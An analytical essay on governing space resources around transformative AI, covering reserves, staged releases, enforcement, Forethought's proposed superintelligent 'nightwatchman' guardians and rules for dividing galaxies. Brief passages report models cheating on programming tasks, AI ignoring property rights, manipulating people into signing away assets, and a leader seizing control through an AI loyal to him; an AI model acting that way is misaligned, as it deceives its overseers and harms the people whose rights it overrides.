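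Renewal clauses work much better for short reserves than for long ones. If each 20-year renewal had a 99% chance of passing, a reserve would have about a 90% chance of lasting 200 years, but less than a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 years, which would take 500 renewals. A reserve meant to allow MacAskill's ten millennia of debate would therefore need some of the permanence that Hanson fears. A reserve of a century or two could have a renewal clause and still probably last long enough for governments to agree on what comes next.

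A long wait might also produce poor thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that a society without economic growth would lose touch with reality, because people who misunderstood the world used to suffer for it in practical pursuits such as hunting and war, though it concedes that the long reflection doesn't clearly rule out growth. Reserving other stars would leave the solar system's energy available, so unless industry expanded very quickly, the reserve itself wouldn't force growth to stop for centuries or more.

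Waiting helps only if thoughtful people are still in charge when the wait ends. Lukas Gloor, quoted by MichaelA, thinks most expected future suffering comes from passing a point of no return by accident, rather than from decisions people make after years of careful thought. A moratorium on launching probes would remove one such point of no return, but it would not stop a dictator from taking over Earth in the meantime and then deciding how to use the galaxies.

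Reflection might not have to take thousands of years. The recent essay *For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI has improved so much since 2023 that another decade of progress could make it a far better adviser on such questions. MacAskill would let AI systems produce arguments but leave moral judgements to people, at least at first. The speed of reflection would then depend on people, who might need decades to absorb arguments that AI could produce in a week.

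### Releasing a little at a time

A reserve could be released in stages. The space supplement to *AI 2040* raises the idea of distributing 10% of space resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. People alive now would have less reason to break the agreement because they would receive something, and later generations could correct mistakes made in earlier rounds.

The last three of the schedule's ten shares would have to come much sooner than its pattern implies. If each gap is ten times as long as the one before, the tenth share would come after ten billion years, when cosmic expansion will have put about 80% of the galaxies reachable today out of reach. The first seven shares are much less of a problem, since the seventh would come after ten million years, when only about 0.2% would be out of reach.

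A critic of the *AI 2040* plan proposes releasing space in stages, by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to some future contest or civic process. The nearest region contains very roughly ten million stars, a tiny part of the total but more than anyone alive could use. The next shell has seven times the volume, so later generations would have far more to decide about than the present one.

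The critic does not say how quickly people should release the shells, which greatly affects how many galaxies remain reachable. If people on Earth released one shell every thousand years, they would get to those ten billion light-years away in ten billion years. By then, about four-fifths of the galaxies would have moved out of reach before they were released. Even one shell a century would lose about a quarter of them. A single thousand-year delay would lose almost nothing, but this schedule would repeat it millions of times. To avoid these losses, the shells would have to get thicker with distance, or people would have to release many of them at once.

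A release date could also start a race. If a reserve expired, whoever had the most rockets on that day could take most of the resources it had protected. Governments would therefore need to allocate each share before releasing it.

Whether the wait itself helps latecomers depends on what happens on Earth. Twenty years without space mining would give them time to develop rockets and robots. But if the leading economy kept widening its lead, as Davidson thinks it might, latecomers would end the wait in a weaker position than they started.

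### Watching launches and factories

Governments could enforce a reserve near Earth through launch licences. The Outer Space Treaty already requires them to authorise their companies' activities, so they could refuse a licence to any mission that would use reserved resources. Even without a new treaty, American rules would cover much of current space activity, since US-based organisations operate about 75% of active satellites, according to the Hoover Institution, an American research institute. But some companies would move to countries with looser rules, and American licensing would not bind China.

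Licensing officials would have a lot of work. 80,000 Hours says launches could rise from hundreds a year to hundreds a day. Officials would have to open the cargo rather than just weigh it, because a small package of machines might be able to grow into a large industry. Companies would object that inspections exposed their trade secrets, and armed forces would object too.

Reserving space resources would also require monitoring activity after launch. A task force convened by the Council on Foreign Relations (2025) found that no single multilateral body can manage space traffic. The task force focused mainly on low Earth orbit, and mines in the asteroid belt would be far harder to monitor.

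Launch licences could not enforce a reserve once factories in space could build their own craft, so inspectors would have to watch the factories. The Outer Space Treaty gives states no right to visit installations in open space, so a reserve would need its own inspection clause, with access as free as in Antarctica. If the number of factories doubled every year, the number of inspectors would have to double too, which would be possible only if the inspectors were machines. Governments would then have to trust one another's machines or agree on who should build them.

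A fast probe to another star may be easier to police than a mine. Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes at least 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, as much energy as humanity now uses in seven and a half hours, so the launch would be difficult to hide. At 1% of the speed of light, the same kilogram needs only about as much energy as a kiloton of TNT releases, and a party to an agreement might launch it unnoticed in violation of the terms. But the probe would take more than 400 years to reach the nearest star. The other parties could discover the launch centuries later and still get there first with a faster craft, provided they knew where the probe was going and the agreement let them chase it.

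Forethought is hopeful about international agreements to limit growth, even though the government or company with the most advanced space industry has the most to gain from cheating. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does, but when the game is repeated, each can punish the other for cheating in the previous round. Forethought thinks countries would be in a repeated game, because spies would soon find out if one of them started to accelerate its growth.

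How well this works in space depends on whether rivals notice the cheating before the cheat's industry has grown too much. If the industry doubles every year and rivals notice after a month, it has grown by about 6%, and they can respond by expanding too. If it doubles every month and they notice after a year, it is 4,096 times its original size, and they may no longer be able to punish the cheat. Governments should therefore inspect several times per doubling.

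An agreement could also give the leader more to lose by guaranteeing it a share of space resources that it can use immediately. Other governments could then threaten to take that share away if the leader cheats. Under a total freeze, a leader that complies gets nothing from space, so it has nothing there to lose by cheating. This favours a partial reserve, such as the one-eighth rule with agreed national shares, over a total freeze.

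### A guardian on every probe

Forethought wants every departing probe to carry a superintelligent AI that would enforce a short universal code at its destination, because no inspector from Earth could watch a settlement in another galaxy. Forethought calls this AI a "nightwatchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

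Under the proposal, the nightwatchman would need to keep a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else in its star system. If necessary, it would monitor new factories and make sure that any new superintelligent AI was either loyal to it or unable to interfere. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried another nightwatchman and obeyed the rules against wasteful racing. It would also prevent settlers from doing anything that could destroy other civilisations or create suffering on an astronomical scale. To enforce this, it or a trusted delegate would probably have to check how the settlers used their computers and other resources.

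It could also make long-distance bargains possible. Someone on Earth might agree to use some resources in a way that a settler in Andromeda values, if the settler promises to do the same in return. If the settler cheats, the person on Earth won't find out for more than two million years, and will have kept the bargain all that time for nothing. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could enforce the promise. Forethought adds, more tentatively, that nightwatchmen might collect taxes for shared needs such as research or defence.

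The same nightwatchman could protect a reserve. If people agreed to leave a group of stars untouched for 10,000 years, the nightwatchman in each neighbouring system could stop probes from going there. Without some enforcement of this kind, the later rounds of a staged release would depend on settlers choosing to leave the reserved stars alone.

Legitimate authorities could update the code. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, or someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, every nightwatchman would receive the change. But an update from Earth would take 1,000 years to reach a colony 1,000 light-years away. If settlers there made the same dangerous discovery a century after people on Earth did, their nightwatchman would have to recognise the danger by itself.

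Voting would be even harder. In about seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies, settlers would be too far away for their votes ever to reach Earth, so "everyone" could not include every settler. People could divide the universe into regions with separate votes, but then the code would no longer be universal.

Forethought concedes that the proposal would lock in a great deal. A code that covered too much, or was too hard to change, could end moral and social progress. One that covered too little would have loopholes, and one that was too easy to change would let people rewrite it for bad purposes. Even a short code would be hard to write. The AI Futures Project wants to prohibit torture and slavery everywhere, but accepts that superintelligent AI might have to think hard to define them precisely. Forethought would delay the probes until people had reflected carefully on the code, and perhaps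 until technology was near its limits and the dangers were better known. People would therefore still need a reserve on interstellar travel first, to have time to design the nightwatchman.

If every colony's guardian has the same design, one flaw could affect them all. Forethought suggests using different designs that enforce the same code, but notes that more designs also mean more chances for one to be faulty. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With a single design, there is a 1% chance that every colony has a faulty guardian. With ten independent designs, that chance is almost zero, but the chance that at least one design is faulty rises to nearly 10%. A single design is safer if one unguarded colony could destroy the universe. Ten designs are better if a faulty guardian would harm only its own colony, because most colonies would almost certainly escape harm.

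The number of colonies also makes reliability difficult. Forethought wants guardians that are 100% reliable, which it admits is impossible today. With 10²¹ stars, a failure rate of one in a million billion would still leave a million star systems without a working guardian. Backups and mathematically verified software might reduce the rate much further, but nobody has verified software anywhere near as complex as a superintelligent AI.

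Settlers would also live under surveillance. Forethought thinks a nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in its star system, and acknowledges that some people would find this incompatible with freedom or privacy. It proposes monitoring lesser matters, such as unpaid taxes, less closely than weapons that could destroy other civilisations. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every available star and cosmic expansion had permanently separated the galaxies. Disasters could then no longer spread between galaxies, but cruelty within a galaxy could continue with nobody left to stop it.

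This proposal is more vulnerable to Hanson's criticism than a simple ban on launches. A ban needs monitoring in one solar system and can be set to expire, while a nightwatchman would rule every inhabited system, perhaps for billions of years, and the settlers could not remove it. Forethought replies that the nightwatchman's powers would be narrow and that people could govern themselves in every other respect. That depends on whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI that provably enforces the code and nothing else. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody can.

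## How reserved resources might be divided

A reserve delays the division of resources, but how people expect those resources to be divided affects what they do while they wait. If governments and companies expect their shares to match their bargaining power when the reserve opens, they have good reason to gather power in the meantime. The space governance supplement to *AI 2040* raises the concern that people would spend the intelligence explosion competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce its risks.

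A standard economic model of contests gives an idea of the waste. Suppose $n$ equally strong rivals compete for a prize worth $V$, and each one's share of the prize equals its share of the total spent on competing. Each then does best to spend

$$x=\frac{n-1}{n^2}\,V$$

Two rivals competing for a prize use up resources worth half its value, and ten use up 90%. They end up with equal shares, which they could have agreed on without competing. In a race to build advanced AI, part of the loss would come from skipping safety tests.

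Agreeing on shares in advance removes the reason to compete only if the strongest party prefers the agreement to a fight. Equal shares for every person would give Americans about 4% of space resources, although the United States produces about a quarter of world output. A president who thought the country could take most of the solar system might refuse that share. But 4% of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts is 800 million, and a government that mainly wants its citizens to be rich would gain little by fighting for more. No fixed share would satisfy a leader who wants to outrank everyone else or to fill the universe with one ideology.

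### Claims for everyone

In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, people around the world receive claims on space resources after superintelligence arrives. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement puts each claim at about a ten-billionth of everything within reach, or two galaxies by Ord's count. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed to the scenario, says the plan also includes an auction of galaxies.

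A critic on LessWrong describes the other main provisions. Owners may sell their claims for assets on Earth. The forecasters consider making owners wait before selling, but call this somewhat paternalistic. They describe a plan to give 10% of the resources to people who behaved altruistically, and they want universal rights to apply in every owner's territory. They accept that rich people would buy up other people's galaxies, leaving a permanent underclass that would still be very rich by today's standards.

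The reader who worked out the size of a claim doubts that most people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to tempt them. People in the scenario also wouldn't need to sell a galaxy to cover their living expenses. According to Alexander, every citizen receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme deflation. Some might still sell because they never expected to leave Earth and would rather have a house by the sea.

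A waiting period before sales would give owners time to learn what their claims were worth. It would need a rule against agreeing to sell later, or buyers could sign contracts with owners on the first day and take ownership of the galaxies when the period ended.

The tenth reserved for altruists would be two billion galaxies. If 1% of the world's people qualified, each would receive about 25 galaxies on top of an ordinary share of a little over two. The critic expects people to game the criteria, and thinks that anyone who fears being left behind will accumulate wealth rather than do good in the hope of a prize. Gaming might do some good, since donations made to win galaxies can still fund vaccines. A more serious danger is that whoever judges altruism could use the prize to reward allies.

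The forecasters don't insist on these details. One of them said in the same discussion that they wanted to make the scenario concrete, and that by then people should in practice hand most such questions to AI systems. He conceded that AI might not become good enough at philosophy by default. If it doesn't, people will have to choose a rule themselves.

### What a galaxy might cost

How much rich people could buy depends on the price. An informal estimate based on wealth in early 2026 sets a ceiling by supposing that bidders exchange everything people own today for all the reachable galaxies:

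$$\frac{\$500\ \text{trillion}}{20\ \text{billion galaxies}}=\$25{,}000\ \text{per galaxy}$$

If only the roughly $260 trillion that people could readily invest is counted, the price per galaxy falls from $25,000 to $13,000. Either way, the price represents a share of world wealth. Someone who has $25,000 today and earns the average return until the auction will still own one part in 20 billion of the world's wealth, however much a dollar then buys. Average wealth per person is about $60,000, enough for roughly two and a half galaxies at the higher price.

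The estimate's lower bound is $250 a galaxy, 1% of its upper bound. At that price, a person with $100 billion could buy 400 million galaxies, or 2% of the total. Whoever held power a thousand years later would probably declare such an auction unfair and cancel the sales, or shoot down the owners' probes. A price that low would suggest either that hardly anyone wanted galaxies or that bidders already expected to lose them.

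Cancelling a sale would be much easier before the probes left, so an owner who feared cancellation would want to launch quickly, and a reserve is supposed to prevent that rush.

The ceiling applies only to an auction in which bidders pay with what they already own. If everyone receives galaxies for free, owners can refuse low offers, and the few claims on sale might sell for far more. The average also covers galaxies that differ greatly. Only about an eighth of the reachable ones are close enough to send anything back to Earth. If buyers cared only about those, the ceiling would be $200,000 for each of them, and the rest would be nearly worthless.

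The estimate depends most on whether people can earn the average return. If world wealth grew a hundredfold while a family's savings grew tenfold, the family could afford a quarter of a galaxy instead of two and a half. Others who discussed the estimate doubted that anyone could hold a fixed share of world wealth for long without constant attention, because managers, new companies and revolutionaries all take some of it. Investors might also lose bargaining power. They earn returns today because production needs their machines and money, and they might earn much less once a small factory could build almost anything from local material.

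### Whether people should be allowed to sell

The LessWrong critic fears that tradable claims would make today's inequality permanent, and cites post-Soviet Russia, where the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. The critic would therefore make shares in space inalienable, so nobody could sell them, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. Laws already forbid people from selling their organs or, in most cases, their pension rights.

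The Russian example supports only part of this argument. Many Russians sold their vouchers because they needed cash during very high inflation, and a generous dividend would remove that pressure. But Russia's richest businessmen acquired some of the largest oil and metal companies through rigged auctions in 1995, in which the government pledged its own shares in return for loans. A ban on selling vouchers wouldn't have prevented that. Similarly, inalienable personal shares wouldn't stop governments from giving away whatever they still held in reserve.

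Tradable claims could also bring back the scramble that a division rule is meant to prevent. If people can buy galaxies, they have a reason to get as rich as possible before AI makes everyone's position permanent, and to oppose safety measures that delay their earnings. The critic thinks this is already happening in Silicon Valley, where people talk about escaping the "permanent underclass". Inalienable shares wouldn't create this incentive, because nobody could buy them.

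The critic regards inequality in space as a matter of life and death. Usable energy could power the computation that sustains a mind, so a person with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as a person with one. But a single star like the Sun could run one person's mind for roughly 10³⁵ years, if someone could store the energy it emits over its life without loss. This estimate uses Bostrom's figure that a star's output could run 10²⁵ human minds, at about 38 watts each. Unequal holdings would matter much more to people who wanted vastly larger minds, or who wanted to create as many happy lives as possible.

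A ban on sales would also forbid trades that make both sides better off. If everything were divided equally among eight billion people, each would own about twelve stars in the Milky Way and two and a half galaxies elsewhere. Suppose Ana never intends to travel far from the Sun, while Ben wants to found the largest civilisation he can and doesn't mind where. Ana would gladly exchange her distant galaxies for Ben's twelve stars, but the ban would make each of them keep property that the other would use better.

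The critic replies that the law already bars people from selling their futures, for example by selling themselves into slavery. Ana isn't selling her future, though, because she is trading distant resources she can't use for nearby ones she can. The critic also suspects that nearly everyone would find some use for a share, if only to mine it and send the output home, but anything sent home from most of the reachable galaxies would never arrive.

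Governments could allow Ana's trade and still limit the concentration of ownership. They could let people exchange one space resource for another but ban sales for money or goods on Earth, so that no one could buy space resources with wealth from before the division. Or they could cap holdings at ten times an equal share, which would leave at least 800 million owners if people owned all the resources. Governments would have to police both rules, because a firm could try to get around them by offering to manage Ana's galaxies in return for 99.9% of what they produced.

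Copying is a problem for any plan that hands out equal shares in several rounds. Someone who can run a copy of their own mind might make many and claim a share for each. In a world of $N$ people, a person who has become $k$ identical individuals receives

$$\frac{k}{N+k-1}$$

of the next round. Eight billion copies would collect half of everything. If the number of copies doubled every month, that would take 33 months, far less than the century between the first two rounds of the forecasters' staged release.

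The critic would count all copies of one person as a single owner. That works on the day of copying, but two copies who have lived apart for a century are different people, and the rule would leave each with half a share. People could also get around the rule by raising children, or designing minds, who agreed with them about everything, though the critic thinks forcing such agreement would violate universal rights. A simpler rule would require anyone who creates a new person to provide that person's share out of their own. People would then gain nothing by copying themselves, but a child's share would depend on how much their parents owned and how many siblings they had.

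### People, states, bidders or everyone together

*Equal shares per person* are easy to explain and don't depend on anyone's current power, but they give galaxies to people who might use them badly. A commenter on *AI 2040* objected to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that letting people with different beliefs live in peace has worked better than wars of religion, and that dogmas rarely survive unchanged for a thousand years. Dogmas may last longer, though, if believers can instruct an AI to keep them and their children faithful. A right to leave would help people born in such a place only if they could reach somewhere that would take them.

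*Shares per state* would be easier to negotiate, because states sign treaties and already run courts and armies. Different formulas would give very different results. If each of the 193 UN members received the same number of galaxies, Tuvalu would have roughly 10,000 for every citizen and India one for every 14 citizens. If shares followed bargaining power, most countries would get very little. Alexander describes the share of AI wealth that other countries receive in *AI 2040* as a gesture that the United States and China don't strictly need to make, since no one else could do much with AI anyway.

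State shares would also give each government power over everyone who later lived in its territory. A deal could guarantee a dictator a fixed part of deep space and leave trillions of future people under his successors. Forethought warns that even democracies might become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for the economy or the army. A treaty could require each state to pass its share on to its citizens, but an autocrat might reject it for that reason.

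An *auction with a common dividend* sells galaxies to the highest bidders and divides the proceeds equally. It looks very different from giving everyone a tradable share, but in principle the two are the same. If $G$ galaxies sell at a price $P$ each, every one of $N$ people receives $PG/N$, which is exactly enough to buy $G/N$ galaxies:

$$\frac{PG/N}{P}=\frac{G}{N}$$

The auction therefore carries the same risk of concentration, and the risk can be greater if the dividend arrives after the bidding, because poorer people can't use it to bid. Governments could avoid this by giving everyone equal credits beforehand and accepting nothing else as payment.

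Under *joint control*, nobody owns a galaxy outright, and the parties decide together how to use it. Some people who discuss these schemes think full ownership is a bad bargain because it includes the right to hide what happens inside the galaxy. Neighbours who feared that an owner might torture digital minds would demand a lot in return for that secrecy, but much less if the owner accepted inspections that reported any cruelty and nothing else. The owner could deceive an inspector, and a hostile inspector could invent an accusation, so both sides would need an inspector that neither controlled, perhaps an AI they had designed together.

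Under partial joint control, people could have the main say over their own allotments, within agreed limits, and pool resources for shared projects. Forethought's proposed taxes on settlers could fund some of these projects, such as setting aside resources for impartial moral purposes. Pooling after a division might fail because each owner hopes the others will contribute. Common ownership from the start avoids that problem but gives a majority the power to block everyone else. In galaxies too distant for contact, people on Earth could exercise joint control only through instructions sent with the probes.

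Some commenters would prefer not to divide space at all. They suggest asking an aligned AI to work out what people would want after much longer thought, an idea called coherent extrapolated volition. Others don't want to be bound by the wishes of a version of themselves that has thought for a thousand years and might seem alien to them. One variant of the idea would follow those wishes only where many different imagined future versions of the same person agreed. It would probably be harder to win voters' support for this than for a plan to give each of them a galaxy.

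### Future people and digital minds

Nobody can give an equal share to everyone who will ever live. If the Virgo Supercluster alone could support 10³⁸ people at once, the eight billion alive now would be entitled to almost none of it. They are also the only ones who can negotiate. The four rules deal with this in different ways:

| Rule | Future people | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per person | Inherit, or wait for a later round | One share each, if the law counts them as people |
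| Shares per state | Depend on their government | Depend on their government |
| Auction with dividend | Benefit if a fund keeps the proceeds | Benefit if they qualify for payments |
| Joint control | Take part once they exist, if they can communicate | Take part if they have a vote |

An auction could be designed to do more for future people than a basic auction does. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and people born after the oil was sold receive it too. A fund built on revenue from space auctions could do the same near Earth, but it couldn't pay anyone in a galaxy beyond the reach of signals. Leasing resources for limited periods would help more, because each generation could set new terms.

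Most future people would probably be born in places that someone else already owned. Protection from that owner might matter more to them than owning a galaxy elsewhere. The universal rights in *AI 2040* could provide that protection under any of the four rules, if someone enforced them.

Digital minds make it difficult to decide what counts as one person. If every running copy of an AI received a share, whoever had the most computers could create the most shareholders, and an equal division would become a division by wealth. If no digital mind received anything, most of the minds in existence might own nothing. Governments could set aside a pool for AI systems and fix its size regardless of the number of copies. Developers would then gain nothing from making more copies, although copies of different systems would still compete over the pool.

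AI systems might also earn shares by cooperating. *AI 2040* includes offers to misaligned AI systems, and a commenter asked why they should be rewarded when aligned ones were not. Rewarding only disloyal systems gives a system that shares most human goals a reason to emphasise the goals it does not share. This is a problem for the common answer that an aligned AI needs no reward because it already wants what people want. A member of the AI Futures Project agreed that aligned systems should be rewarded too, partly because many systems would fall between aligned and misaligned, and said that more research was needed on how to do it.

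### Whether anyone's claim would survive

All four rules assume that superintelligent AI, or whoever controls it, will respect them. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that this assumption is wrong, because property rests on force and superintelligence would have far more force than any court. Spanish soldiers took Aztec gold because they could, and a chief executive who had aligned a superintelligence to himself would hardly step down just because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. Several AI systems might respect one another's property to avoid war, but they would have no reason to include humans. Even an AI that obeyed the letter of the law could persuade people to sign away everything they owned.

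Alexander replied that nobody will own anything if AI is misaligned, but that an aligned AI would not necessarily redistribute all wealth out of benevolence. Companies currently train models to follow a written specification, which includes serving users and obeying the law. A chief executive who wanted the models to be personally loyal instead would need the alignment team's help, probably for months, without anyone alerting the government. If training models to follow a specification somehow works for superintelligence too, today's institutions could carry over into the new economy, and money might keep its value.

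Others answered that models already cheat on programming tasks, so training on a specification doesn't make them follow it reliably. They also pointed out that a whole company might favour itself over the rest of the world, and that this would be easier to arrange than one person's secret plot. Alexander accepted that no present method generalises fully. He argued that if humanity survives, someone will have found a method that does, and that training on a specification is as likely as any other to be that method.

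Another participant thought it more than 90% likely that superintelligence would ignore property rights. In some of the remaining outcomes, a company's board controls the AI and has to divide space somehow. The board might use shareholdings because they are convenient, which the participant considered about 1–2% likely. A different reply defended some form of ownership, arguing that billions of people will want different things and property lets each pursue their own. Shares in future computing power might serve that purpose better than ownership of galaxies.

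The essay makes a persuasive case against expecting AI shares to turn into galaxies, but a weaker one against a division that governments agree on while they still control the technology. Governments could build the rule for that division into the AI that enforces it, such as the nightwatchmen that Forethought proposes. The essay also remarks that a well-aligned AI would have no reason to preserve an arbitrary distribution of wealth. That is a reason to doubt that tradable claims would stay with whoever acquired them on the market, but it doesn't count against equal shares.

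Alexander has a separate objection to scrambling for a larger share. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on Astral Codex Ten in January 2026, he argues that the futures in which oligarchs capture everything fall in a narrow range between annihilation and plenty. He thinks ordinary people would be fine even in those futures. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander's worst case for them is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He thinks people who spend these years trying to get a moon 20% bigger than everyone else's would be wasting their best chance to do something that people in the future will remember.

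This advice suits a well-off engineer better than a government. One man's pledge doesn't bind the other possible winners, and a state that ignored the division might leave its citizens dependent on a rival's charity. But the price estimate supports Alexander on individual choices. A millionth of the reachable galaxies would cost between $5 million and $500 million, and someone who accepted roughly those figures still thought an altruist could do a hundred times more good by giving the money away now.

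## Whether to settle rules before transformative AI

Someone could think that a race for the Sun's energy would end badly but that today's diplomats can do nothing useful about it. They might expect AI to determine who rules the Earth before anyone builds much in space, or trust later governments with better advisers to write better rules. Others think governments should agree on rules now, while nobody earns money from the Moon or the asteroids.

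### The case for acting early

The argument for early rules has five premises:

1. Once transformative AI arrives, someone could make very large claims in space within a few years.
2. Some of those claims would be very hard to reverse.
3. Rivals can agree more easily while none of them knows who will lead.
4. Governments and companies are already setting precedents that later rules will build on.
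5. Few people work on the question, so a little more effort could make a large difference.

Therefore, people should try to settle at least some rules before transformative AI arrives.

The premise about speed is mostly a judgement, since nobody has measured how fast industry in space could double in size. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but accept that it may never happen. They argue that much of the preparation would waste little if it proved unnecessary, and compare waiting for certainty to waiting for smoke before buying home insurance.

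Physics gives good evidence that nobody could recall a probe from a nearby star, but within the solar system, whether a claim lasts depends on politics. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and still draws power from that land. But Britain and Spain lost most of their empires, so a lead in territory doesn't always last.

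Theory and some history support the premise about ignorance. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Outer Space Treaty while they were still racing to the Moon.

States are clearly setting precedents, including four national mining laws and the Artemis Accords. It is less clear that anyone can shape those precedents through new treaties. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by around 2027, mostly because senior international civil servants had told them so. By late 2026 the UN working group was aiming for principles that might not be binding.

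Whether precedents would survive transformative AI is a matter of judgement. 80,000 Hours points out that the American Constitution lasted while the country's population grew more than 100-fold. But that growth took more than two centuries, and constitutions that failed early are less likely to come to mind as examples.

The best-supported premise is that few people work on the problem. Jordan Stone estimates that 10 to 15 people work on space governance with the long-term future in mind, equivalent to about three full-time workers, and he is about 90% sure he knows of all of them. 80,000 Hours had earlier counted fewer than five such people, among 400 to 500 working on space governance of any kind. The small field may be a missed opportunity, or others may have looked at the problem and seen little chance of success. A shortage of researchers is also a reason to do more research, not a reason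 to adopt any particular rule.

### If someone already controls the Earth

Rules for space would matter little if an AI system or a small group had already taken control of the Earth. 80,000 Hours expects transformative AI to arrive before large projects in space, because those projects probably need automated engineering from such AI. The accompanying social upheaval could then undo any existing rules. Davidson's argument that a country could outgrow all others without leaving Earth also supports this objection to settling rules early.

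Stone accepts that early rules may not matter much if AI either ruins everything or solves everything, but he thinks many futures lie between those extremes. Robots might become good enough to build industry in space before any AI is wise enough to govern it. Several governments or companies might control competing AI systems, with none strong enough to dominate. Leaders might also ignore excellent AI advisers. In such futures, people would start with whatever institutions existed when advanced AI arrived, and whoever already held the launch sites, fuel depots and best lunar ground would have a head start.

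A rough calculation shows how much the objection takes away. Suppose there is a 30% chance that control is still undecided when the contest moves into space, which is about the weight that Stone gives that stage. Suppose also that an early rule has a 5% chance of surviving until then, and would make the future 1% better if it did:

$$0.30\times0.05\times0.01=0.00015$$

The expected gain is 0.015% of the future's value. With stakes this large, that could easily justify the work of a few dozen people. The estimate doesn't show that they would do more good on this than on AI safety, which would also help in the other 70% of cases. The 5% and the 1% are guesses, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten.

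For most institutions, preventing AI from freezing them seems a better use of time than trying to fix them all first. If AI would freeze today's ownership of space resources, it would presumably also freeze dictatorships and inequality on Earth, and nobody can fix all of those in ten years. Interstellar probes are an exception because a wiser government could later redistribute land or replace a constitution, but it could not bring back a probe. Governments also don't need to perfect the world before they agree to hold probes back.

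Stone argues that early space rules matter more if an intelligence explosion comes closer to 2060 than to 2030, because a few companies might already run large mines on the Moon or the asteroids by then. A later date would also leave more time to write the rules, so they would not be more urgent.

### A leader strong enough to ignore a treaty

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if an exclusive grab for space resources clearly violated international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. A power that could seize most of the Sun's output could also ignore the law, but it would not start out that strong. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill proposes pressing for a reading of the Outer Space Treaty that makes such "seizers keepers" grabs plainly illegal.

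A clear rule would mainly save time. In the Mercury model, a swarm needs about thirteen doublings to match humanity's present energy use. If it doubled every month, that would take about thirteen months, and governments would lose nearly half of that time if they argued for six months over whether the swarm was legal. With a rule already in place, they could start by discussing what to do about the breach.

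Clear law could also restrain the leader from inside its own organisation. Forethought suggests requiring AI systems to follow the law, as a protection against coups. If developers did this, a company that wanted to grab the asteroid belt would need its AI systems to help break a law they had been trained to obey. An ambiguous treaty would give those systems much less reason to refuse. This protection fails if a government behind the grab can change the law or train its own systems differently.

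Enforcement might also improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could one day verifiably constrain their automated armies to obey a treaty, or hand enforcement to AI "treaty bots". The leading country would have to accept these restrictions while it still felt unsafe without them. They also warn that such a commitment could persist after both sides regretted it.

None of this would stop a leader that was already stronger than everyone else combined. Early intervention is also dangerous, because attacking a nuclear power's mining company could start the kind of war the rules are meant to prevent.

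### Bad rules that last

Governments may write worse rules now than they could later, and then be unable to get rid of them. 80,000 Hours gives this as a reason to be wary of pushing new space laws, though it thinks cautious research carries much less risk. Its example of a rule that could go wrong is a requirement that everyone share all resources and solar power from space, which would leave hardly anyone with a reason to go and get them.

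80,000 Hours also warns that later decisions may override early rules altogether. A rule that disappears can't do lasting harm, but some rules may be more likely to survive than others. A leading country would have good reason to keep a rule that lets it own whatever it extracts, and to drop one that limits how much it may take. Early lawmaking could therefore leave behind only the rules that favour the strongest. Anyone campaigning for a rule should first ask who would still want it once one country was far ahead.

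If governments wait to write rules, companies will keep setting precedents by mining and selling resources, and first come, first served may become the rule without anyone having chosen it. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities on the Moon* (2026) finds that most non-Western countries that made proposals wanted safeguards against such a rule, but that only a minority of policy and legal scholars support freezing territorial claims in space.

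The renewal clauses Forethought favours would limit the damage from a mistake, but they would also make it easy for a leader to let a good rule lapse.

### Leaving the work to better AI

People sometimes waste effort by starting early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs by hand just before AI makes the search far faster. If advisers with better AI could design fair rules for sharing the solar system in an afternoon, years of conferences beforehand might add nothing.

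They reply that some opportunities will close before that help arrives. Treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. An AI adviser could draft a treaty overnight, for example, but a parliament might still take a year to approve it. The people in office when superintelligence arrives may also have to decide quickly, using beliefs they formed long before.

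MacAskill and Moorhouse's other reason for settling rules early is that agreement depends on not knowing who will win. They say a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of all resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, because the first fifth is worth far more to it than the last. Once a country has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

A simple model shows how the bargain changes as the winner becomes clearer. Suppose the value of a share $s$ to a country is $\sqrt{s}$, so that four times as much is worth twice as much, and the loser of a race gets nothing. A country with a chance $p$ of winning accepts a guaranteed share only if

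$$\sqrt{s}\ge p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s\ge p^2$$

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share it accepts | Most its rival can get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 70% | 49% | 51% |
| 90% | 81% | 19% |
| 99% | 98% | 2% |

Equal shares are possible until the leader's chance of winning passes about 71%. Above that, the two can still make a deal, but its terms get steadily worse for the rival as the leader's chance rises. Early talks could also fail in this model. For example, if each side believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 64%, and no division satisfies both. A leader that values every extra galaxy as much as the first would want a share equal to its chance of winning, so it would gain nothing from insuring against a loss.

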